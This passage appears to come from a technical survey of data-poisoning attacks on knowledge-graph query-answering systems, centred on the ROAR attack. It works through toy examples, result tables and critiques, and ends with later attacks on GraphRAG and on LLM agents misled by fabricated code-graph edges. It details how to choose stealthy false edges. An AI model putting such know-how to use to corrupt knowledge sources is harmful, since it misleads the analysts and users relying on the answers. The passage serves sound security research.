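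The main reason to expect dilution is that only six of roughly 750,000 examples are bad. An entity has only one vector, which has to fit all of its edges. As a rough model, suppose training places an entity at the point on a line that minimises the sum of squared distances to where each of its edges would put it. If every true edge would put it at 0 and one false edge would put it at 6, it ends up at 6/(n + 1), where n is the number of true edges. With two true edges it moves to 2, and with 99 it moves to 0.06. Similarly, all edges of a relation share its parameters, so one false launch-by edge among thousands barely changes the launch-by operator, but one among ten might change it noticeably.

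ROAR depends on false facts having only a local effect. In the preprint, Xi and colleagues assume that false facts placed around a few entities hardly change the embeddings in the rest of a large graph, and they report that their experiments confirm this. In the 2023 paper, they make a similar assumption but let the embeddings of the anchors' neighbours change as well.

A local change in positions can still affect a wide range of queries. Every query that starts from DDoS uses the DDoS vector, whichever relation it follows, so if the false edge moves that vector, answers about who studies DDoS attacks or which countries suffer them may change too. With exact matching, a false launch-by edge cannot affect a query that never uses launch-by.

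### What intersection and projection do to a shifted entity

The one-dimensional box example, with credential-reset at 8 and firmware-restore at 10, shows how far an entity must move before the ranking changes. Suppose retraining on the false edge moves only DDoS, and moves it to the right.

| Position of DDoS | Final box | Distance to credential-reset | Distance to firmware-restore |
|---|---|---|---|
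| 1 (before the attack) | 6.7 to 8.9 | 0.04 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 7.5 to 9.7 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 2.5 | 7.9 to 10.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 8.3 to 10.5 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

Small shifts narrow the gap without changing the order, and the false answer ranks first only after DDoS has moved by more than 1.5. An attack can therefore change the model a lot and still fail.

The weights in the intersection set this threshold. In the example, Query2Box gave the DDoS branch a weight of 0.8, so each unit of movement in that branch shifts the result by 0.8. If the weight were 0.2, the result would shift by only 0.2, because the BusyBox branch would carry most of the weight. The attacker cannot simply look up which branch matters more, because a neural network computes the weights for each query from its branches, and a shifted branch may change its own weight. GQE with mean pooling weights the branches equally at the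 pooling step, though the networks before and after that step complicate the effect of a shift.

Averaging also weakens a protection that exact intersection provides. The false edge DDoS —launch-by→ Miori does not change the exact answer to the analyst's question, because Miori fails the other condition. But the edge can still pull Query2Box's DDoS branch towards Miori, which shifts the average and may lower Credential-reset in the ranking. ROAR attacked models with learned intersections, but it scored the attacks on the final ranking, which does not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the moved entities.

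Projection then carries the shift along the path. For GQE, which multiplies the query vector by a matrix at each hop,

error after hop i = Rᵢ × (error after hop i − 1) + new error at hop i

Suppose each hop adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction. If the matrices stretch errors by a factor of 1.2, the total error is 0.1 after one hop, 0.22 after two and 0.364 after three. If they shrink errors by a factor of 0.8, the total still grows, to 0.18 after two hops and 0.244 after three. Query2Box adds a displacement at each hop instead of multiplying by a matrix, so an error in the anchor's position stays the same along the path. Its boxes also widen at every hop and include more wrong entities.

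Errors can build up because neither model replaces its intermediate estimates with actual entities. If the vector for "malware that launches DDoS attacks" is slightly off, the next projection starts from the wrong place. Errors in different directions can partly cancel, and intersection with an accurate branch can bring the estimate closer to the correct position, so errors may not build up as steadily as in the arithmetic.

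Results on clean graphs fit this account. Gregucci and colleagues grouped answers to 3p queries in their rebuilt FB15k-237 benchmark by how many of the three links were missing from the training graph. ConE, which represents queries as cones, had an MRR of 0.101 with one missing link, 0.050 with two and 0.036 with three. This drop comes from ordinary prediction errors, and nobody has measured whether an error that an attacker plants at the first hop grows the same way.

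### CQD: a changed link score

In CQD, a false edge can affect answers only through the link predictor. The predictor trains only on single links, so a false edge adds one false example and its inverse, and does not multiply into 2p and 3p training pairs. However, a query of any shape can use the altered score.

The usual training objective makes true and false edges compete directly. As Bai, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Answering Complex Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs via Query Computation Tree Optimization*, describe it, training maximises

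share(b) = exp(φ(a, r, b)) / the sum of exp(φ(a, r, e)) over all entities e

for each stored edge from a to b. If Mirai is the only entity stored as launching DDoS attacks, the best possible fit gives it a share of 1. With Brickerbot stored too, the best fit gives each of them one half. Adding a false edge has taken score away from a true one, which cannot happen in exact matching.

Even after training on the false edge, a predictor may score it lower than a typical true edge, because the vectors for DDoS and Brickerbot also have to fit all their other edges. The following illustrative example assumes this lower score.

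For example, a graph might lack the edge from Mirai to credential-reset, which is needed to answer the 2p question "what mitigates the malware that launches DDoS attacks?" The predictor gives the stored edge from DDoS to Mirai 0.95 and the missing edge 0.8, so under the product the true answer, credential-reset, scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The attacker injects DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot, and retraining raises that edge's score from 0.1 to 0.6. The stored edge from Brickerbot to firmware-restore scores 0.95, so the false answer, firmware-restore, rises from 0.095 to 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 but stays in second place. The minimum gives the same order, with 0.8 for credential-reset and 0.6 for firmware-restore.

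The minimum and product t-norms differ in which false edges are worth adding. Under the minimum, an edge helps a wrong answer only if it raises that answer's lowest branch score. Suppose a wrong entity scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 on the three branches of a 3i query. Raising the 0.1 to 0.6 lifts the minimum only to 0.3, because the third branch is now the lowest. Raising the 0.3 instead would increase the product but leave the minimum at 0.1.

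The product also performs better on clean data. Yin and colleagues report that FIT reaches an MRR of 0.516 on 3i queries in FB15k-237 with the product and 0.447 with the minimum. They did not compare the two under attack.

Taking the minimum can also misrank answers when relations score on different scales. Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues give the example of a question about which Germans produced the music for the film *Constantine*. The actor Sam Shepard scores 1.2 for being German and 7.4 for producing the music. The composer Klaus Badelt scores only 0.5 for being German, but above 7.4 for the music. Shepard ranks first because each man's lower score is the one for nationality. In such a case, a false edge about nationality could decide the answer, but one about who produced the music would have no effect.

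CQD-A multiplies each link score by 1 + α and adds β, and learns these adjustments from complex queries. False training queries can therefore influence the model again, but only in a limited way. Because the link predictor stays frozen and the adjustment adds only 0.03% to the number of parameters, a few false query-answer pairs can do little to teach the model one particular false answer. Retraining the predictor on the altered graph would again let false edges change what it learns.

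### Systems that read the stored graph

Dilution protects these systems much less. Gregucci and colleagues built CQD-Hybrid by changing only how CQD scores edges. CQD-Hybrid gives every edge in the training graph the maximum score of 1 and rescales all predicted scores to between 0 and 0.9. An injected edge therefore gets the same score as a true one, however badly it fits the vectors.

In the DDoS example, this reverses the result. The table uses the same predictor scores as before, with 0.8 taken as the rescaled score of the missing link. The true answer's scores are assumed to stay the same after retraining.

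| System and t-norm | True answer | False answer before the attack | False answer once the edge is stored | False answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQD, product | 0.76 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.57 |
| CQD, minimum | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| CQD-Hybrid, product | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| CQD-Hybrid, minimum | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Once the false edge is in the graph, firmware-restore has a path made entirely of stored edges and scores 1 × 1 = 1, while credential-reset scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A better predictor would not move credential-reset back to the top, because an answer that needs a missing link scores at most 0.9. For queries without negation, any wrong answer whose reasoning tree the attacker can complete with stored edges will outrank every right answer that depends on a prediction.

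An incomplete false path has no such guarantee. If the edge from Brickerbot to firmware-restore were also missing and had a predicted score of 0.7, the false answer would score 0.7 and rank below credential-reset. Inserting all the false edges needed under exact matching therefore guarantees a score of 1, though fewer may be enough if the predictor scores the remaining links highly.

Even without an attacker, a wrong entity with one stored link has an advantage over a 2i answer whose links are both missing. If the true answer scores 0.6 on each branch, its product is 0.36. A wrong entity with a stored link on one branch, which scores 1, needs only 0.37 on the other to beat it. This probably helps explain why CQD-Hybrid has half the MRR of plain CQD on such answers in the rebuilt FB15k-237 benchmark (0.054 against 0.108).

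QTO (Bai and colleagues) and FIT (Yin and colleagues) follow the same rule, with a smaller gap between stored and predicted edges. Both set stored edges to 1, but QTO caps predictions at 0.9999 and FIT caps them at 0.999. On the standard tree-shaped queries, the two systems give identical results if they use the same table of edge values, use the product for "and", and take the maximum over intermediate entities. Both compute the edge values from the graph and the predictor, so an operator who saves the tables has to rebuild them before an injected edge can affect answers, but doesn't have to retrain the predictor.

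Right answers that need no missing link are safer in both QTO and FIT. For queries without "not", both systems give a score of 1 to every answer that stored edges support. Yin and colleagues confirmed this for FIT, which reached an MRR of 1 on such answers for every query type without "not" that they tested. A false answer with a complete stored path can tie with these answers but cannot score higher. The order in which a user sees the tied answers would then depend on how the software breaks ties.

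The false edge also raises the scores of other predictions, because FIT scales each row by a factor that depends on which edges are stored. In the DDoS row, the shares are 0.5 for Mirai, 0.1 for Brickerbot and 0.05 for Miori. When only the Mirai edge is stored, the factor is 1/0.5 = 2 and Miori's score is 0.1. Adding the false Brickerbot edge raises the factor to 2/(0.5 + 0.1) = 3.33 and Miori's score to 0.17. QTO multiplies the shares by the number of stored edges in the row, so the same edge raises its factor from 1 to 2 and Miori's score from 0.05 to 0.1.

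This side effect can even raise the score of a true answer. Suppose the row is empty and the attacker adds an edge to which the predictor gives a share of 0.1. FIT's factor rises from 1 to 10, which raises a missing true edge with a share of 0.5 to the cap of 0.999. The false edge still scores slightly higher. In QTO, the factor stays at 1, so the true edge stays at 0.5.

When a query contains "not", one stored edge can remove a true answer, as in exact matching. FIT scores a negated condition as 1 minus the edge's value. If a query asks what targets BusyBox but does not launch DDoS attacks, Brickerbot has a stored edge for the first condition and a value of 0.2 for the launch-by edge, so it scores 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. After the attacker adds DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot, that edge's value becomes 1 and Brickerbot scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

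GNN-QE and UltraQuery also read the stored graph, but their networks learn how much to pass along each kind of edge instead of fixing a stored edge's value by rule. The other edges around an entity may dilute a false edge's effect, since they contribute to the same result. A false launch-by edge can also influence a mitigate-by projection, because the networks pass numbers along edges of every relation. Determining how much a particular edge would change an answer requires an experiment.

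### How true answers lose rank

In exact matching, adding edges to the graph never removes an answer to a query without "not". This guarantee partly holds for systems that combine link scores. Yin and colleagues' proof that FIT keeps every supported answer relies on the fact that a t-norm never decreases when one of its inputs rises. So if a false edge only raised one link score, no answer's own score could fall.

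In CQD-Hybrid, credential-reset keeps its score of 0.8 throughout the attack but still drops from first place to second because firmware-restore overtakes it. If a query has only one right answer and that answer started first, this drop lowers its reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.5. Any number of false answers can move above it in this way.

Retraining can also lower the true answer's score, as when Brickerbot takes part of Mirai's share. Query2Box and GQE don't guarantee that the true answer will keep its score, because they compute distances from vectors that retraining can move in any direction.

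CQD's beam search keeps only k entities for each variable, which is another way to lose a true answer. Bai and colleagues point out that it discards valid intermediate entities whenever there are more than k of them. A false edge can cause the same loss by putting a wrong entity in the top k, where it displaces a valid one.

Suppose k is 2 and the candidates for the unnamed malware in the DDoS question are a well-documented botnet at 0.95, Mirai at 0.7 and Brickerbot at 0.1. The search keeps the botnet and Mirai. If the edge from Mirai to credential-reset scores 0.95, credential-reset gets 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. A false edge that raises Brickerbot to 0.75 makes the search drop Mirai before it scores any mitigation. If the edges from the botnet and Brickerbot to credential-reset each score only 0.1, the best remaining path gives credential-reset 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The false edge can lower credential-reset's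 score in this way even if Brickerbot leads to no plausible answer.

The risk depends on the beam size, which varies widely. When Gregucci and colleagues tuned CQD, the best beam size k for 3p queries was 8 on FB15k-237 and 2 on NELL995. For 2p queries it was 512 on both. A false intermediate entity is far more likely to displace a true one from a beam of 2 than from a beam of 512. CQD-Hybrid caps its beam at 512 even when more stored entities fit the variable, so true intermediates can also be crowded out when an entity has more than 512 matching edges. QTO avoids this problem because it has no beam, and FIT avoids it on tree-shaped queries.

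Extra candidates seem to make the answer harder to find even if no true intermediate drops out. Gregucci and colleagues counted the stored entities that matched each query's intermediate variables and found that CQD's MRR generally fell as the count rose. They suggest that some of these entities lead the model to follow the wrong link next. An injected edge into an intermediate variable adds one more such entity. This could matter a great deal if only one entity matched before, but probably not if 100 did. The study used clean graphs, so it tested neither case.

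## The ROAR experiments: attacking a query-answering system through its graph

Only experiments such as ROAR can show whether false edges survive training and change answers on a full-sized graph. In the 2021 preprint, Xi and colleagues attacked one system for cyber threats and one for drug research. They changed parts of the method for the 2023 paper and attacked systems built on four graphs.

### How the attacker chooses false edges

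The attacker can't see or retrain the real system, so they first build a surrogate. They sample queries with their answers from the surrogate graph and use them to train a model of the same general type as the real one. In the 2023 experiments, the surrogate graph was a random sample of the real graph's facts, with 70% included in threat hunting and 50% elsewhere. The surrogate's projection and intersection networks had two layers, compared with four in the real system.

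An edge is either in the graph or not, so the attacker has no gradient to follow when choosing edges directly, and retraining a model for every possible set of 100 edges would take far too long. The attacker instead first finds embeddings for certain entities that would make the attack succeed, then looks for false edges that would move those entities' embeddings toward them.

In the 2023 version, the attacker moves only the trigger's anchors and their neighbours and holds every other entity fixed. Gradient descent adjusts these few vectors to minimise

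loss = (average distance from trigger queries to the chosen answer) + λ × (average distance from other queries to their correct answers)

The first part makes the attack work, the second part hides it, and λ sets the balance between them. For a disruption attack, the attacker instead maximises the distance from trigger queries to their correct answers.

A one-dimensional example with made-up numbers shows how the two parts conflict. Entities are points, relations are displacements and intersection is a plain average. BusyBox is at 0, DDoS at 1, PDoS at 3.5, Mirai at 3, Brickerbot at 5, credential-reset at 8 and firmware-restore at 10. Target-by adds 4, launch-by adds 1.5 and mitigate-by adds 5. One question asks how to mitigate malware that targets BusyBox and launches PDoS attacks. Its two branches land on 4 and 5, which average to 4.5, and the last hop leads to 9.5, nearest to the correct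 answer, firmware-restore. The same question about DDoS attacks leads to 8.25, nearest to credential-reset.

Now suppose the attacker moves BusyBox so that both questions return credential-reset. The move also spoils the simpler question "what targets BusyBox?", whose two answers, Mirai and Brickerbot, fit best with BusyBox at 0. If this question alone makes up the second part of the loss, and we use squared distances, the best positions are:

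| λ | Position of BusyBox | PDoS question leads to | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.75 | 8.625 | credential-reset |
| 0.1 | −1.25 | 8.875 | credential-reset |
| 1 | −0.35 | 9.325 | firmware-restore |

An attacker who cares too much about hiding the attack ends up without one.

Nobody can simply place BusyBox at −1.25 in the real system, so the next step is to find false edges that would make training put it near there. For every moved entity v, every relation r and every unmoved entity v′, the attacker computes

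fit(v, r, v′) = −distance(v projected along r, v′)

and keeps the 100 edges with the highest fit. On the threat-hunting graph, that means about 4 million candidates for each moved entity. A plausibility rule cuts the number down: the graph must already contain an edge with the same relation between entities of the same two categories. DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot passes, because launch-by edges already run from attacks to malware. If the chosen edges reproduce the desired positions poorly, the attacker can repeat both steps.

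In the example, target-by leads from −1.25 to 2.75. If Miori is at 2.5, the false edge BusyBox —target-by→ Miori has a fit of −0.25, which is close to perfect. Suppose, as in the earlier rough model, that training places BusyBox at the average of the positions its edges imply. Its edges to Mirai, Brickerbot and Miori imply −1, 1 and −1.5, so BusyBox lands on −0.5. The answer to the PDoS question changes only once BusyBox passes −1, which takes five false edges to malware at about 2.5.

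None of the five edges would change the exact answer to either question if the malware launches neither kind of attack. Under exact matching, the attacker needs only one edge, from Brickerbot to credential-reset. ROAR's search could pick that edge but does not favor it, because fit measures closeness, not whether an edge completes a false path. Edges that corrupt an embedding model may therefore be useless against a graph database, and vice versa.

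The second means of attack is to plant misleading evidence for the query, for instance by making malware show extra behaviour. The attacker computes which extra vector, when intersected with the query, brings the result closest to the chosen answer, then searches backwards from that answer along stored edges for matching evidence. In Xi and colleagues' Brickerbot example, the search runs from credential-reset to Miori to RCE, so the analyst ends up asking about malware that launches both PDoS and RCE attacks. The extra condition can make credential-reset appear as an answer because intersection in an embedding model acts more like an average. With exact matching, an extra condition could only remove answers. By default the attacker may add two such conditions. An attacker who combines both means alternates between them, choosing new edges for the altered queries and new conditions for the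 altered graph.

### The graphs and the systems under attack

The 2023 experiments used a different type of system for each domain. The last column gives the MRR of correct answers to queries without the trigger, before any attack.

| Domain | Entities | Relations | Facts | System | Clean MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat hunting | 178,000 | 23 | 996,000 | Query2Box | Vulnerability 0.98, mitigation 0.95 |
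| Medicine | 85,000 | 52 | 5,646,000 | GQE | Diagnosis 0.76, treatment 0.71 |
| Freebase | 15,000 | 237 | 620,000 | KG2E | 0.56 |
| WordNet | 41,000 | 11 | 93,000 | KG2E | 0.75 |

Xi and colleagues built the threat-hunting graph from public vulnerability reports, the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques and the US National Vulnerability Database. A vulnerability query uses evidence about an incident to find the flaw the intruder is probably exploiting. A mitigation query adds a step to find the remedy. The medical graph comes from a public collection for finding new uses for drugs, and it supports diagnosis and treatment queries in the same way. The other two graphs are FB15k-237 and WN18, which is drawn from the WordNet dictionary database.

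The test set had about 1,800 queries that contain the trigger and about 1,800 that do not. Each query joins two, three or five paths, so none is a plain 1p query. Before training, Xi and colleagues removed facts relevant to the test queries, which forced the systems to infer missing links. Each task had one default trigger and one chosen answer:

| Task | Trigger | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Google Chrome —target-by→ V? | bypass a restriction |
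| Mitigation | Google Chrome —target-by→ V —mitigate-by→ V? | download new Chrome release |
| Diagnosis | sore throat —present-in→ V? | cold |
| Treatment | sore throat —present-in→ V —treat-by→ V? | throat lozenges |
| Freebase | Doctor of Medicine —edition-of→ V? | The Communist Manifesto |
| WordNet | United Kingdom —member-of-domain-region→ V? | United States |

They picked answers that the clean system ranked low, but several are still sensible in context, since colds cause sore throats and lozenges soothe them. Such answers may already lie fairly near the trigger in vector space, which would make steering easier. *The Communist Manifesto* is a harder test because it has nothing to do with a medical degree.

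The ROAR experiments compared its attacks with two published attacks on link prediction, adapted to use the same triggers, aims and number of edges. Both baselines choose false edges that bring the trigger's anchors closer to the chosen answer, without considering the queries in which the trigger appears.

### Steering results

This table shows how false edges alone changed the rank of the chosen wrong answer on trigger queries.

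| Task | MRR before | MRR, better baseline | MRR, ROAR | Hits@5, ROAR | Ranked first, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 35% |
| Mitigation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 37% |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 25% |
| Treatment | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 52% |
| Freebase | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 43% |
| WordNet | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 30% |

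The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the two columns before it. Let p be the share of queries that rank the chosen answer first. The remaining queries that have it in the top five rank it fifth at worst, so

MRR ≥ p + (Hits@5 − p)/5, which gives p ≤ (MRR − Hits@5/5)/0.8

A hundred false edges were enough to put the chosen answer in the top five for at least half of the trigger queries in five of the six tasks, but they put it first much less often. An analyst reading a shortlist would usually see the false answer, while a program that uses only the top result would avoid it in at least half of the cases, or close to half for treatment queries.

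In the paper's introduction, Xi and colleagues report a success rate of over 0.97 for misleading the medical system. This is the Hits@5 for treatment queries when the attacker uses both false edges and altered queries. With false edges alone, it is 0.86. The combined attack had an MRR of 0.71 on these queries, so by the same formula it ranked throat lozenges first at most 65% of the time. Combined attacks were less successful on the other five tasks, with a Hits@5 of 0.88 on Freebase, 0.86 on WordNet, 0.72 on mitigation, 0.71 on vulnerability and 0.52 on diagnosis.

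ROAR beat both baselines on every task, by a wide margin on Freebase and threat hunting and a smaller one on diagnosis. Xi and colleagues attribute this to ROAR optimising for sampled queries rather than the distance between two entities. That is plausible, since bringing Google Chrome closer to the chosen answer does little if the other branches of the query still lead to other answers. However, the baselines are adapted from methods designed for another task, so they are easy to beat.

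Xi and colleagues also deleted a quarter of the vulnerability and diagnosis entities and asked for remedies that are reached through them, as an analyst might with a previously unknown flaw. False edges alone still raised the MRR of the attacker's chosen answer by 0.26 for mitigation and 0.40 for treatment, while the baselines raised it by at most 0.03. The attack therefore doesn't need the graph to contain the particular flaw or disease that a query passes through.

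### Disruption and damage to other queries

This table shows how far disruption attacks lowered the MRR of the correct answer.

| Task | Before | Better baseline | False edges alone | Both means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Mitigation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Diagnosis | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Treatment | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Freebase | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
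| WordNet | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

If the system used exact matching, false edges could not cause any of these falls, because the queries contain no "not". In this experiment, the MRR for the correct vulnerability fell from 0.91 to 0.58 although the attacker deleted nothing. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from wrong answers rising in the ranking and how much from the query vector moving away from the correct answer.

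Treatment queries were the easiest to steer and the hardest to disrupt. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the medical graph, where most treatments are linked to many diagnoses. This fits the exact analysis, in which alternative routes protect true answers but don't keep false ones out. But the medical graph was also the only one they paired with GQE, so GQE could just as easily be the cause.

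The attacks did little measurable harm to queries without the trigger. With false edges alone, average MRR on these queries fell by 0.05 at most, and by less than that in ten of the twelve combinations of task and aim. The baselines did more damage, lowering MRR by up to 0.12. ROAR's side effects were probably small partly because of the second part of the loss and partly because of the size of the graphs.

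An average over 1,800 queries can hide local damage, though. If the false edges move Google Chrome's embedding, the queries most at risk are those that start from Chrome but follow another relation, such as one to its versions or vendor. A sample drawn from a graph of 178,000 entities would contain few of them, and neither ROAR paper reports separate results for them. The published results suggest that the attack is hard to notice in overall accuracy, but someone who regularly asks about Chrome might still notice it.

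### What the attacker needs to know

In medicine and on the two general graphs, the attack lost little effectiveness when Xi and colleagues cut the surrogate graph from all of the real graph's facts to half of them. On Freebase, for instance, Hits@5 for the chosen answer fell by less than 0.15. In threat hunting, the attack also lost little effectiveness down to 70% of the facts. It weakened sharply below about 30%, or 50% in threat hunting, and on Freebase Hits@5 for false edges alone dropped by more than 0.39.

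A real attacker may do worse than these thresholds suggest. A random sample covers the graph evenly and contains only facts from the real graph, whereas a copy assembled from public sources would be sparse in some regions and have extra facts in others. This unevenness matters because the attack depends mainly on the region around the trigger.

The attack weakens more when the surrogate is the wrong type of model than when only its size or depth is wrong. In the preprint, Xi and colleagues varied only the surrogate's size and depth, and the MRR gain on vulnerability queries fell from 0.53 to 0.48 or 0.50. In the 2023 paper, they prepared the attack on GQE and ran it against Query2Box in threat hunting, and did the reverse in medicine. The table gives the change in MRR from false edges alone.

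| Task | Steering gain, same type | Steering gain, other type | Disruption loss, same type | Disruption loss, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Mitigation | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Diagnosis | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Treatment | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that ROAR transfers across models, pointing especially to the versions that alter queries. The results are much weaker for false edges alone. With a mismatched surrogate, that version kept 29% to 41% of its steering gain on queries other than treatment queries. On diagnosis queries, it gained 0.08, less than the 0.13 that the better baseline gained in the main experiment. They don't report how the baselines perform with a mismatched surrogate, so ROAR may not keep its lead over them in that setting.

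Both surrogates in this test were query embeddings with learned projections and intersections. Nobody has tried to transfer ROAR's edges to CQD, QTO or the graph-network systems, which differ from Query2Box far more than GQE does.

### The number of edges

A hundred edges make up 0.01% of the facts in the threat-hunting graph and less than 0.002% of those in the medical graph, but they are a much larger share of the facts near the trigger. The threat-hunting graph has fewer than six facts per entity on average, and the attacker places all hundred edges around one anchor and its neighbours. A hundred edges is also far more than exact matching would require.

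Xi and colleagues varied the number of false edges together with the number of conditions added to the query. The combined attack came close to its best results with 50 to 100 edges and one or two added conditions. Steering attacks did worse with 200 edges. Xi and colleagues also note in their USENIX talk slides that gains shrink and can reverse as the budget grows.

Xi and colleagues attribute the drop at 200 edges to the search scoring each edge separately and taking the highest-scoring ones, so extra edges may interfere with one another. Lower-ranked edges also fit the desired positions less well. If either explanation is right, the drop is a flaw in this search and offers defenders no real protection. An attacker could stop at 100 edges, or choose each new edge based on those already chosen. Xi and colleagues didn't try the second option.

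### Differences between the two papers

The preprint and the 2023 paper both report attacks on a Query2Box system for threat hunting, but several of their results differ. The first row of the table gives the MRR of correct answers, and the other rows give the MRR of the attacker's chosen answer after a steering attack. Before the attack, the chosen answer's MRR was 0.00 in the preprint and 0.04 in the paper.

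| | 2021 preprint | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Clean system, vulnerability | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| False edges alone, vulnerability | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| False edges alone, mitigation | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Altered queries alone, vulnerability | no effect | 0.55 |
| Altered queries alone, mitigation | no effect | 0.68 |
| Both means, vulnerability | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Both means, mitigation | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The preprint and the 2023 paper report conflicting results for altered queries. In the preprint, Xi and colleagues found that adding conditions to a query could not steer the threat-hunting system at all without false edges. They suggested that a few extra conditions could not move a query to an answer so far from the correct one. In 2023, altered queries alone worked better than false edges on every task, and the paper doesn't discuss the reversal.

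A change in the search may explain it. In the preprint, the attacker looks for extra conditions close to the correct answer, but in the 2023 version the search starts from the chosen wrong answer and grows outwards. Conditions that the wrong answer already satisfies should pull a query towards it much more strongly. The preprint's results complicate this explanation, because altered queries partly steered its second system, which predicts the relation between a drug and a disease or gene.

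The second study is weaker evidence about multi-step queries because the answer is a relation, not an entity. The graph had 97,238 entities, and the attacker could add 400 false edges and 20 extra paths per query. An attack succeeded if the attacker's relation ranked first. For drug–disease pairs, false edges alone raised the success rate from 0 to 0.10, altered queries alone to 0.22, and the two together to 0.46. In the preprint's introduction, Xi and colleagues write that ROAR reached over 99% success in both studies, but their results support this only for vulnerability queries in threat hunting.

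The clean systems also differ more than expected. An MRR of 0.98 means almost every correct answer ranked first, even though Xi and colleagues had removed relevant facts from the graph. The 2021 system scored 0.61 on a similar graph. Its test queries joined more paths (three, five or seven), its networks had two layers while the later ones had four, and its trigger started from Android OS, with a low-severity Android flaw as the chosen answer. Any of these differences could affect both the clean scores and the attack. The 2021 attacker also seems to have worked from the full graph, which might explain the stronger vulnerability result but not the weaker mitigation result.

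The second paper changes too much at once to be a replication of the first. Both papers find that false edges alone can steer a learned system considerably, that altered queries disrupt it more than false edges do, and that combining the two methods is nearly always the strongest attack.

### Explanations that nobody has tested

Xi and colleagues offer a reason for most of their results, but they rarely vary one factor at a time. Unlike the baselines, ROAR samples trigger queries, protects other queries, and moves the anchors' neighbours as well as the anchors. Neither paper includes a test that drops each feature in turn, which would show which of them produces ROAR's advantage.

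The experiments also lack two simple controls. One would add 100 random but plausible edges around the anchor. If those lowered the correct answer's MRR by nearly as much as ROAR did, most of the disruption would come from clutter. The other would add the few edges that complete a false path under exact matching. On a mitigation query, for example, a single edge can link a flaw that meets all the conditions to the wrong remedy. Training might dilute that edge's effect, or the edge might do as much damage as many of ROAR's hundred. Without these controls, we don't know whether the optimisation in vector space is worth the effort.

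Each task also has only one trigger and one chosen answer, apart from a few alternative triggers in threat hunting, and the papers give single figures with no spread over repeated runs. The gap between 0.04 and 0.39 is too large to be noise on that trigger, but the gap between the 2023 vulnerability and mitigation results, 0.39 and 0.41, could easily change with another anchor.

### Later attacks on related systems

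Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of ROAR or a later attack on embedding models that answer logical queries. Research has moved to systems in which a language model uses a knowledge graph.

Some of these attacks make the insertions that exact matching would suggest. *RAG Safety* (2025) follows a question's relation path to the entity just before the answer, then uses the path's last relation to link that entity to a wrong answer. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) targets a link that many questions share. If several chains include the link from B to C, a competing edge from B to a false entity can divert all of them. This attack succeeded on 87.8% of 130 three-hop questions. *BadSKP* (2026) is closer to ROAR because it aims to make only questions that involve a trigger entity fail. On those questions, however, the model refuses to answer or gives an irrelevant answer instead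 of naming a chosen entity.

In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) call ROAR the closest earlier work, though they describe it as an attack on link prediction. They attacked AI agents that send exact queries to a 42-million-node graph of software code. In one scenario, they added a chain of three functions, including an input sanitiser that does not exist. Before the change, the agent could not confirm that anything on that path cleaned user input. Afterwards, it traced the false chain and concluded that the risk of SQL injection, in which hostile input runs as a database command, appeared to be mitigated.

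The main test covered nine language models. When the prompt directed them to query the graph, they accepted the false security claims in all 269 valid trials, but with open-ended prompts the rate was between 3% and 55%. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report a minimum of one or two changed nodes or edges per objective, compared with ROAR's default of 100 edges. This difference would be expected if an exact query returns a false edge unchanged while training weakens its effect, but the two attacks also differ in their tasks and success criteria.

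## Whether multi-hop queries are easier to corrupt than single links

In ROAR's experiments, adding conditions with "and" made a system harder to steer towards a chosen wrong answer. Adding a hop made steering harder in one experiment, made it easier in another and made no difference in a third. Neither ROAR paper includes a single-hop (1p) query, so multi-hop queries can only be compared with link prediction indirectly.

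### The argument from chains

The usual reason to expect multi-hop queries to be fragile is that a chain fails if any of its links fails. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, put this as a formula for language-model agents that search documents one hop at a time. If an attack succeeds at each hop with probability p, independently of the other hops, it corrupts a chain of k hops with probability

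1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.3 this gives 30% for one hop, 51% for two and about 66% for three.

The hops of a query in a knowledge graph may well fail together rather than independently, because they share entity vectors, a training run and an attacker. If each of three hops fails with probability 0.3, the chain would fail 30% of the time if they always failed together, the same rate as a single link, and 90% of the time if no two ever failed together. ROAR's experiments don't record failures hop by hop, so they can't show where a real system falls between these limits.

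The formula also uses the same chance of success at every hop, however many hops there are. Suppose an attacker can add 100 false edges, and the chance of success at a hop is proportional to the number added there, reaching 0.3 with all 100. Splitting them evenly over three hops gives a chance of 0.1 at each, so the chain fails 27% of the time, slightly less often than a single link that receives all 100. An attacker who knows which hop is weakest would do better to concentrate the edges there.

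A wrong intermediate entity doesn't always produce a wrong answer. On the toy graph, a system that mistakes Miori for Mirai will still find credential-reset, because credential-reset mitigates both.

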